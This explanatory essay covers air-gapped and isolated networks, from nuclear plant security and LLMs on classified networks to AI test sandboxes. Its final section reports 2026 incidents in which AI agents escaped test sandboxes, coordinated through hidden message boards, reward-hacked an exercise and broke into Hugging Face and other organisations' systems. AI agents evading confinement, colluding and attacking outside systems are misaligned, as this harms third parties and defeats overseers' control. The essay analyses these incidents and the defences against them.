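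The times come from NRC (2003), a notice to other reactor operators. Computers at the plant slowed on the morning of 25 January as the worm's traffic filled the network. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that gathers the readings they would most need in an emergency. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which collects readings from around the site, and that outage lasted 6 hours and 9 minutes. The NRC acknowledged that the losses had burdened the operators but did not consider the event significant, because the worm had not affected the plant's control and protection functions.

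The reactor had been offline since February 2002, when workers discovered a hole in the reactor head, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The display also had an analog backup, which a worm could not infect. Even if the reactor had been at full power, the operators could probably have shut it down safely, though with less information. NRC regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only" communication, as OODA Loop (2003) reported, and that inner separation held.

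The outer one had eroded in a familiar way. The NRC had warned operators in February 2002 about connections that bypass network defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning but didn't tell the engineers who maintained the plant's computers. Those engineers also hadn't heard of Microsoft's patch, which had been available for six months. Afterwards the company listed every external connection and put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

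The NRC didn't require other plants to do the same. According to CBS News, the NRC published its recommendations so late because FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged the effects of the infection. So the regulator depended on the company to report the problem. Since 2015, a separate NRC rule has required plants to report certain cyber attacks.

The next well-known incident occurred in March 2008, when an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch plant in Georgia. The computer was set up to synchronise data with the control network, and when it restarted, it reset the data there. The plant's safety systems interpreted the reset data as a fall in the level of cooling water and shut the reactor down for two days. A firewall would not have prevented this, because there was no attack and the link was working in both directions, as its builders had intended.

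### The 2009 rule and the security levels

In March 2009 the NRC adopted a computer security rule, 10 CFR 73.54. The rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (eCFR), requires each operator to provide "high assurance" that it has protected the systems involved in safety, security and emergency preparedness. The operator must identify which devices need protection, write a plan and submit it for approval.

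The rule does not mention air gaps or data diodes. They became binding through operators' compliance plans. The NRC published a guide describing one acceptable way to comply, and the industry wrote a template along similar lines. Each operator then submitted a plan, usually based on the template. According to Dorman's *Operating Nuclear Power Stations in a Regulated Cyber Security Environment*, the approved plan became part of the plant's operating licence. An operator could propose something else, but once the NRC had approved a plan with a diode in it, removing the diode would have broken the terms of the licence.

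The guide sorts a plant's systems into five levels that roughly match the site's physical security zones. The levels are numbered in the opposite order from the Purdue model's, so the most important equipment is at the highest level.

| Level | Matching physical zone | Traffic in the original guide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area, with the safety and security systems | Sends data to level 3 and accepts no communication started from below |
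| 3 | Protected area | Sends data to level 2 and accepts no communication started from below |
| 2 | The rest of the operator's site | Monitored and restricted at the boundary |
| 1 | Corporate offices | Monitored and restricted at the boundary |
| 0 | The public, including the internet | Outside the operator's control |

The industry's template is a little looser. It generally allows a firewall between levels 4 and 3 but calls for an air gap or a diode between levels 3 and 2. Nothing in the offices or on the internet can therefore reach levels 3 and 4 over a network.

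A plant that uses a diode has one-way isolation, not an air gap in the official sense. Suppose a coolant pump has begun to vibrate:

1. A sensor on the pump sends its reading to a monitoring computer on level 3.
2. That computer passes the reading to software on the plant's side of the diode. Network programs normally wait for the recipient to confirm each message, and here no confirmation can come back, so the software confirms receipt itself.
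3. A transmitter turns the reading into pulses of light in a glass fibre. The far end of the fibre has a light detector but no transmitter, and the plant's end has no detector.
4. Software on the business side uses the pulses to update a copy of the plant's database.
5. An engineer at headquarters notices the vibration in the copy and telephones the control room.

An intruder at headquarters could falsify the copy, and the engineer might then give bad advice. But the control room staff can check the advice against their own instruments, and the intruder cannot send anything to the pump.

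Software updates have to travel the other way, so staff bring them in on removable media, which Byres considered just as dangerous as a cable. A draft of the revised guide, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), accepts this as long as the operator makes sure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it on the way. Plants scan the drives at dedicated kiosks. Scanning would have stopped Agent.BTZ once antivirus companies could recognise it, but not Stuxnet, which nobody had seen before.

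The same draft loosened the language on isolation. The original guide prohibited a device on a lower level from starting communication with a higher one. It called complete digital isolation the most secure way to meet many of the rule's requirements, and preferable whenever feasible. The draft changed the policy on communication from below to "deny-all, permit-by-exception", with a written justification and risk analysis for each exception, and called isolation only "a mechanism" for meeting the requirements. It kept the one-way flow from level 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. Perhaps the drafters only wanted to cover cases that the original had ignored, but the draft also made it easier for a plant to justify an inbound link. The NRC announced the final revision in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023).

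### What inspectors found and what operators complained about

Operators agreed to take the most urgent steps by the end of 2012 and the rest later, on dates that varied by plant. The early steps, listed in the NRC's *Description of Milestones 1*, included protective devices between security levels and controls on thumb drives and laptops. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, announced in *Nuclear Power Plant Response to the Cyber Threat* (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2013) that every American plant had isolated its key control systems by the deadline, with either air gaps or hardware devices.

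The NEI represents the operators, so its word alone is weak evidence. But the NRC began inspecting plants that same month and had visited every one by 2016. According to the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), these first inspections verified that the operators had separated the higher levels from the lower ones. Inspectors found deficiencies, and a second round checked that the operators had corrected them. A third round began in 2017 and covered the complete programmes.

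This is better evidence than McGurk's figures for private industry, because the plants did not volunteer and inspectors went to all of them. But it is less detailed, because the NRC generally withholds the specifics of security findings. Outsiders can't tell whether a typical deficiency was a forgotten modem or a missing signature.

The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, reviewed the inspections in June 2026 and found redundant and time-consuming tasks, as well as inspectors who did not always report their hours accurately. The review made nine recommendations. One, on whether inspectors judge findings consistently, was still open in July (NRC OIG, *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, 2026).

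Operators complained mostly about how much equipment the rule covered. Most had committed to about 147 security controls for each critical device, and they had identified hundreds or thousands of such devices. A plant with 1,000 of them would have had to consider 147,000 combinations of control and device. Later guidance let operators assess similar devices together and apply fewer controls to less important ones.

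In June 2014 the NEI petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule to equipment whose compromise could directly damage the reactor core, sabotage spent fuel or trigger an emergency shutdown. It argued that plants were spending time and money on fax machines, pagers and hand-held calibration devices that had nothing to do with sabotage. The NRC refused seven years later in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), answering that an attacker could also cause damage indirectly, for example through support systems. It added that the rule had only ever required protection for devices that could adversely affect an important function, and that each operator had to decide which devices those were.

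The NEI did not ask for permission to reconnect the reactors, which it had boasted of isolating the year before. Diodes seem to have been one of the cheaper parts of the programme, since a plant needs only a few, whereas the paperwork grew with every device on the list.

### Gundremmingen and Kudankulam

Malware has reached nuclear plants since then, but in the two best-known cases there is no public evidence that it reached a reactor's controls. Both plants were outside the United States and under other regulators, but their operators also relied on isolation.

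In April 2016 the German utility RWE announced that it had found malware at Gundremmingen, its nuclear plant in Bavaria. The infected computer, added in 2008, displayed data from the equipment that moves fuel rods. RWE also found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, that staff used with office computers. The malware included Conficker and Ramnit, both common and already years old. Ramnit needs an internet connection to send stolen files to its makers or give them remote control, and the infected plant computer had none. RWE said there was no danger to the public and brought in Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

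As with Agent.BTZ, someone had probably carried the malware in unknowingly, and the isolation then made it largely useless to its makers. But the isolation had not kept it off a computer next to the fuel-handling equipment, and malware written for that equipment, as Stuxnet was for the centrifuges at Natanz, would not have needed the internet.

The malware at Kudankulam, in southern India, was more worrying because somebody had aimed it at the plant. In late October 2019 researchers found a sample of Dtrack, a spying program, that contained login details for the plant's internal network. Kaspersky had linked Dtrack to Lazarus, a group the US government connects to North Korea. On 29 October the plant said that its control systems were not connected to any outside network and that an attack on them was "not possible".

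The next day the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, which runs the plant, confirmed the infection. India's computer emergency team had told it about the malware on 4 September. The corporation said the malware had been on one user's PC in an internet-connected administrative network, and that this network was isolated from the critical internal network. Pukhraj Singh, a security analyst who had helped alert the government, said the intruders had also reached the domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. An intruder there could have read much of what was on the office computers. Even if Singh was right, that does not establish that anyone reached the reactor controls.

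The operators are the main source for the most reassuring part of both stories, and neither published an investigation that outsiders could check. Kudankulam's first statement was also misleading, because it ruled out an attack on the controls but didn't mention the spy program on the plant's office computers. I still expect the basic claim to be true. An operator that lost a plant's controls to an intruder would have had trouble hiding an unexplained shutdown, though it could more easily hide an intruder who only watched.

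### What kept the isolation in place

Natanz was isolated too, and determined governments got through. The intruders at Kudankulam may also have worked for a government, but there is no public evidence that they tested the barrier around the reactor controls. The reactor cases are therefore better evidence of whether owners keep a barrier than of how much it can withstand. Since about 2012, American plants have kept a separation that most factories gave up. They did this by re-isolating networks that had gained connections, as those at Davis-Besse and Hatch had.

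Inspection is part of the explanation. FirstEnergy was warned about bypass links in 2002 and still had such a link the next year. Ten years later, operators knew that an inspector would check the boundary. An inspector is also more likely than the plant's staff to ask about a consultant's network connection, because the staff are used to it.

The licence gives the inspectors their authority. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day. A more convenient data link would save far less than that. The NRC has not needed to shut down a reactor over a computer network, and the threat probably works better because it is so disproportionate. A water utility faces no similar threat, because a regulator can't shut off a town's water as a penalty for connecting a modem.

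The small number of plants also helps. The United States has fewer than 60 sites with working power reactors but about 50,000 community water systems. A few dozen inspectors can visit all the reactor sites, and each site has its own security staff to talk to.

But strict supervision might not have lasted if plant companies had badly wanted to connect. A large reactor usually runs at full power for months, so there is little to adjust from outside. Federal rules require licensed operators at the controls around the clock, so remote control would not save their wages. Headquarters mostly wants information, which a one-way data diode can deliver. Factories and waterworks had a stronger reason to connect because they wanted remote support and central control.

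These causes are hard to separate because American plants have had all of them at once. In 2003, the operator of Davis-Besse already had little to gain from remote control and held a licence that the NRC could withdraw, yet it had connected everything except the safety systems. The main change after that was a specific rule enforced by inspectors. This suggests that the rule led plants to isolate their outer networks, while the innermost systems stayed separate partly because older safety rules required it and partly because many were analog.

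### Small reactors and fewer inspections

Several companies are now designing reactors that would remove the last of those conditions. Microreactors produce a few megawatts, enough for a mine, a military base or a remote town, and some designers want them to run with few or no operators on site because staff would cost too much relative to revenue. A 5-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $100 per megawatt-hour earns about $3.9 million a year. Keeping two operators on duty at all times takes about ten employees, who would cost $2 million a year at $200,000 each, or about half the revenue. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, the same ten people would cost less than 1% of revenue.

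A reactor that runs itself and only reports its condition can send that data out through a diode. A reactor that people operate from a distant control room also needs an inbound link. A designer could limit that link to one command, to shut down. An intruder who took control of the link could then cut power to a mine that the reactor supplies, but could not make the reactor run too hot. Commands to restart the reactor or raise its power would carry more risk, but they are also the ones that would spare engineers from flying to the site.

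The NRC has written a separate computer security rule for plants that use Part 53, its new licensing route for advanced reactors. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance", though the NRC already treats the two phrases as equivalent. The larger change is that protection must be proportionate to the harm an attack could do, measured partly by the radiation dose people outside the site might receive. A very small reactor may be unable to cause a dose above the limit whatever an intruder does, in which case its owner could justify much lighter protection. The NRC has thus given new reactors something close to the narrower scope it refused existing ones in 2021.

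The new rule neither allows nor forbids remote operation. The details will depend on guidance, which is still changing. The NRC issued *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) in March 2026 and proposed a revision in June, in *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026). Designers of new reactors can at least build in the separation from the start. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) shows how to assign a reactor's systems to security zones during design, which should be cheaper than finding an outside connection, such as a consultant's line, 25 years later.

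Meanwhile the NRC is inspecting existing plants less. Since 1 January 2026 it has inspected each plant's computer security every three years instead of every two. Two inspectors and a specialist spend a week on site, about 70 hours of inspection, and examine three critical systems. A plant that runs realistic tests of its own defences can reduce this to about 45 hours. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners also voted to scale back oversight more generally. Together with changes from 2025 and further proposals for security inspections, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which cites the industry's improved performance. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) links the plans to a reorganisation pushed by the Trump administration.

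The plants' good record is a fair argument for fewer inspections if the operators would have kept their networks separate anyway; if they did so because of the inspections, it is an argument for continuing them. The diodes will stay for now, since they are in the licences and cost little to keep. But if somebody adds a new link for a weekend's work, the NRC could now fail to notice it for up to three years.

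## Language models installed on top-secret networks

Since 2024, American companies have installed language models on government networks that are separate from the internet. The agencies using them wanted to protect their own documents, not to contain a dangerous AI. An intelligence analyst can't paste a top-secret report into the public version of ChatGPT, so the agencies needed models on the networks where they keep such reports.

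### Microsoft's deployment of 2024

On 2 May 2024 Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before. His team had spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The cloud is on a network that only the US government can reach, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. When Microsoft announced the model, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

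Chappell described the model as static. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. When an analyst asks about a document, the computer uses the weights to answer but doesn't change them, so the model learns nothing lasting from the document. Chappell said this was for security, because a model that learned from one analyst's questions might later reveal what they contained to another analyst who had no right to see it.

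That protection covers only what is stored in the weights. The model can still combine facts from all the files it has permission to search. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a warning from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom that a model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which military units are about to have trouble, even if no single document contains that assessment. Someone in Manning's position could then leak the assessment by carrying out one page instead of a database.

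Manson did not report how Microsoft updates the model. The model can't learn while in use, so someone has to bring in a new version or additional training from outside, unless the agencies train it further on their side of the boundary.

### Which models run on classified networks now

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, engaged the AI developers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work on national security tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But in practice it came to depend on Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, later called relying on a single model a mistake.

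Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies to put AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) names Oracle as the eighth.

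The agreements cover two of the department's "impact levels", which rank cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. Level 6 is for secret information, and level 7 usually refers to top-secret and other more restricted networks. But an agreement to deploy a model doesn't show that anyone is using it yet, and several of the eight companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing.

Michael's remarks in September 2026 are better evidence of actual use. He said the military had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, Palantir's military data system, had moved months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He didn't give version numbers or say which models were on the secret network and which were on the top-secret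 one. Google had also agreed to supply models for classified use, according to a news report cited in CNA's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, but the agreement doesn't prove that Gemini was running on those networks.

It is harder to tell whether these models act as agents, which carry out tasks by running code or operating other software instead of only answering questions. The department wants them to, and its AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network to develop and test agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). MeriTalk reported that by November a military team had used Maven and other platforms to build agents, one of which cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Maven handles classified work, so some of these agents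 may already run on classified networks, but the team's leader didn't specify which network any of them used.

An agent on an isolated network can't reach outside websites, but like a human insider, it is already behind the air gap and can use anything there that its account has permission to access. On SIPRNet, the military's secret network, that could include a large number of databases, because the government connected so many to it after 2001.

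### What isolation costs

OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, almost 14 months before Microsoft's classified launch, and it released a successor, GPT-4o, within two weeks of that launch. Microsoft may have installed a later variant of GPT-4, in which case the lag between public and classified release was shorter.

The delay has probably shrunk since then. Michael said Maven's users had seen "the newer versions" of ChatGPT, and the department replaced most of its classified AI within about six months of blacklisting Anthropic, though it had an unusually strong reason to hurry. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US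 military gets its own ChatGPT today*). If approval can run eight weeks late on an unclassified platform, it could easily take longer on a secret network.

A model without live internet access can't look up anything that happened after its training data ended. It can search documents on its own network if somebody has built a search tool there. For much intelligence work, those documents matter more than public websites, but staff still have to import news reports, software manuals and anything else the model needs from outside.

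Much of what makes a commercial model useful is in the software and services around it. *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* lists what an owner must recreate inside the boundary, including the software that connects the model to other programs, the monitoring, the user accounts and the audit records (Galpin-Swan, 2026). Galpin-Swan sells this work for DXC, a company that builds isolated AI systems, and he gives no prices, but the list is plausible. Support is also slower when the developer's engineers can't log in from their office. If OpenAI finds a dangerous fault in a model, it can correct the public version centrally, but an isolated copy keeps the fault until somebody brings in the correction.

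The same barrier keeps the developer from seeing how people use its model. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, the company would have struggled to check from outside whether the military was following them.

The one rough estimate of lost productivity comes from an official, who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. This is one person's impression, and GenAI.mil is not an isolated network, so the difference reflects restrictions on the software more than the lack of internet access. Those restrictions may differ between users, since a Navy photograph from July 2026 shows the GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build agents. Still, a worker who believes the difference is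 that large has a strong motive to get around the rules.

WIRED reported in October 2026 that an employee of the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The system was on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the employee wanted to automate writing code and setting up servers, and the agent ran there for two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. It did not say whether it denies that anyone made the connection, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal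 Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026).

WIRED found no sign that intruders had reached a classified network. But the military often tests software on NIPRNet, which is unclassified, before moving it to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could behave normally during those tests and turn malicious after the move. Stuxnet's makers took a similar route by infecting the enrichment plant's suppliers instead of attacking the plant directly.

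A new model has to enter by a similar route. If its weights fill one terabyte, staff could carry them in on a hard drive, or an automatic guard could pass them through, the method DISA has used for other software since 2025. The receiving side can check the developer's digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. But it can't read the weights as it would a message, or scan them for known malware as it would a program, because they are only numbers, and researchers have no reliable method of finding every hidden behaviour in them. The network's owner therefore has to test the model and trust the developer about anything the tests can't establish.

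### RAND's design for a secure data centre

The Microsoft project adapted an existing supercomputer and cloud. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for a facility that would be secure from the start (RAND, 2026). Inference means running a trained model. The design is meant to protect the model against the most capable foreign governments, which might steal its weights, tamper with them or read users' data.

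The design has three main elements:

- The engineers partition the system, so that an intruder who takes over one part does not gain the rest.
- Data diodes control the direction in which data can move between parts.
- Formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program or circuit meets its specification, cover the most important components and the rules by which the parts exchange data.

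A model behind diodes needs two to answer questions, one to carry questions in and one to carry answers out by a separate path. The owner can inspect each path and limit how much data passes through it. If 10,000 people each receive 20 three-kilobyte answers a day, the answers total 600 megabytes. If the owner limited the outgoing path to that amount, a thief who used all of it would need more than four years to steal one terabyte of weights. Even with a limit ten times higher, to allow for busy periods, the theft would take more than five months, and someone might notice that no answers were getting through.

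The same limit would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, but it would not stop a model from giving harmful advice, because a persuasive paragraph is no larger than any other answer. The proofs don't help with this either, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a language model ought to say. Proofs are practical for small components with exact specifications, which is why RAND wants each component to have only the features it needs.

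RAND researchers say that owners could build these centres now with proven technology, but they also recommend detailed design and prototypes first, so nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. They acknowledge that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the centres unsuitable for general use, and recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

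Fixed software may be the hardest of these limits for the Pentagon to accept. Michael wants several competing models because, he said, the leading model changes every month and maybe every week. An owner could replace the weights without changing the surrounding software if the new model ran on it. Otherwise, engineers would have to change programs they had already proved secure and repeat at least part of the proof.

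### Running a finished model and training a new one

All the classified deployments described here use models that their developers had trained elsewhere. Training makes much heavier demands on a barrier:

| | Running a finished model | Training a new one |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Questions, documents and an occasional new version | Very large data sets, new code and practice tasks |
| How often the software changes | Rarely, if the owner will accept an older version | Often, as researchers try things and fix faults |
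| Who needs access | Users and a small maintenance staff | Researchers and engineers |
| What a thief could take | The weights and the users' data | The weights, the training data and the methods for making the next model |

The last row largely follows *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American policy institute FAI. That paper treats training centres as a separate class of infrastructure because so much of value is in one place, and counts both insiders and foreign governments among the threats.

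Isolated training is still possible. A developer can copy in its data sets before training starts and have agents practise on stored copies of websites. OpenAI and Anthropic moved in that direction in 2026, after their own isolation had failed. But RAND's fixed software would suit a research team badly, because much of the team's work is changing the software.

For people who want to isolate an AI until they know how it behaves, training and early testing matter most. GPT-4 had been sold to the public for over a year, and millions of people had tried it, before Microsoft installed it on an air-gapped network. The classified deployments are therefore good evidence that an isolated model can be useful, but weak evidence that a developer could keep an untested one isolated.

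### AI as a reason to connect control networks

Intelligence agencies brought the model to their data, but many factories and utilities send their data out to a model because the supplier runs it in the cloud. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for these operators, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies noted that some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and warned that AI can create new routes for attackers on the internet to reach a plant.

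To show how an owner might weigh the benefits, the agencies invented a plant that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and lower maintenance costs by 15%. The figures are fictional, but a manager who believed them would have a reason to connect much like the one that led factories to adopt business software in the 1990s. The agencies even list the separation between office and control networks among the complications of adopting AI.

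But they don't recommend giving up the separation. Their main advice on connections is to push data from the plant to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the control network. Data passing to the business network should travel one way and stop in a buffer where staff can audit it. Any new remote-access link needs approval and should go through the plant's existing buffer zone. Owners should also ask whether a supplier's product can run on site or without a constant internet connection, and insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

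This works well for the generator, whose readings can leave through a data diode, but less well when AI runs on the controllers, because the agencies also advise owners to keep updating their models with new plant data. If the supplier retrains the model in the cloud, the new version has to get back into the plant. Staff can carry it in by hand, as they do with software updates at nuclear plants, but a supplier with many customers would probably rather send it over a network.

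An AI that runs outside the plant and adjusts its equipment also needs an inbound link. The agencies want a person involved in such decisions and a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They also worry that operators who rely on AI will forget how to run the equipment without it, which would make disconnecting in an emergency harder.

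All of this advice is voluntary. No inspector checks whether a factory follows it, the way one would check a diode at a reactor, and suppliers can still sell devices that need the internet.

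## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: failed isolation and the removal of live internet access

OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep part of their training and testing off the internet. This work involves models that are unfinished or that the companies haven't decided to release. In several cases in 2026, the models got onto the internet anyway and broke into other organisations' computers. By October, both companies had also withdrawn live internet access from work that used to have it. The isolation did not extend to public chat products, which have been able to browse the web since 2023.

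### OpenAI's doubts about air gaps in 2024

On 3 May 2024, a day after Microsoft switched on its isolated model for American intelligence agencies, OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which set out six protective measures, including network isolation. In it, OpenAI accepted that air gaps protect sensitive systems such as the controls of critical infrastructure, but called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved in isolating "inherently connected systems like AI services".

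OpenAI's main concern was the theft of a model's weights. Unlike the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, which can be kept offline without giving up the money, weights in a safe are nearly useless, because customers have to reach the computers that hold them and researchers need them on research computers to develop the next model. OpenAI therefore preferred "flexible network isolation", which lets the most sensitive AI work run offline while other work stays connected. It added that somebody has to manage the computers, and that "management requires access".

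The complaint about the word is fair, because the industry uses it loosely. But "flexible isolation" is no more precise. The aim is to have fewer routes in and out, but the term doesn't specify which connections may stay. The six measures address hackers, dishonest staff and faults at cloud providers, but not the possibility that the model itself could act as an intruder. Those priorities were reasonable in 2024, when models could do little hacking without a person's help.

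### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking exercises. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, which were virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave them no direct internet access. The company used weaker safeguards than its products have because it wanted to learn how much the models could do.

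The sandboxes did have one important link, to Artifactory, another company's package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Programmers often download ready-made packages of code, and OpenAI wanted its models to be able to install them too. Artifactory could reach the internet, but only to fetch packages. A factory that keeps an update server in its buffer zone has much the same arrangement, which is safe only while the server in the middle is used only to deliver updates or packages. Flaws in Artifactory let the agents use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the open internet.

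From there they attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the package service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
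| 26 June | Gained administrator rights in the service | |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident and began repairs |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Finished rebuilding the service |
| 10–12 July | Found exposed login details for Hugging Face and broke into its servers | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
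| 20–21 July | | Connected its agents to the attack and disclosed this |

The agents first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that ended the episode. One team had seen early signs in May, but the managers who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Similarly, IT staff at the Davis-Besse reactor had never passed a warning on to the plant's engineers. OpenAI's security staff treated the outage as a service problem, so they repaired the service and kept the link. The agents got back on the internet the day the rebuilding finished, using what OpenAI's technical report calls a separate, previously unknown vulnerability.

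Enikos.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had emailed managers months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests. According to the employees, the managers answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought (the working notes a model produces on the way to an answer) and flags misconduct, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors before making it.

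The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Developers call this reward hacking: scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the July message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had also read that the test checked how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

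A hard exercise with no acceptable way to give up, and a very large amount of computing time, were enough to cause this behaviour; the model did not have to dislike confinement. The agents' behaviour also varied with their surroundings. Some read the message board and declined to take part. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its public products, attempts to compromise infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold.

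Older sandboxes may have seemed stronger than they were because earlier models rarely tested them. According to OpenAI, those models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox's limits. A newer model, built to work on one task for a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and says it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. A week later it reported that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems, starting in April.

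The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, built by an outside company, in which they search a simulated network for hidden information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the company's test environment had left a connection open, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's Artifactory connection, this one served no purpose, and nobody knew it was there. It resembles the cellular modems that contractors installed at small waterworks and that never appeared in the utility's records.

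As Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* points out, Claude had no boundary to defeat. The three cases went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The fictional company in the exercise happened to share its name with a real internet domain.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. A security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware installed this one, and the package stole login details from it.
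- An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the research model stopped its attack during part of the run, after identifying the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

The count later rose to four. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to search its records, which missed a set of tests that had also been online. Staff came across that set in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the breach had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the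 same partner, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports.

OpenAI had a similar case in tests run with the security company Irregular. A misconfiguration connected OpenAI's models to the public internet, and one of them broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI says the model also found and used login details for the site. The case is so similar to Anthropic's first that the two developers may have used the same exercise. If they did, one supplier's mistake reached several customers, as the FBI and EPA suspected had happened at waterworks where contractors reused network designs. Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of models getting past the limits of their test environments, according to Enikos.gr.

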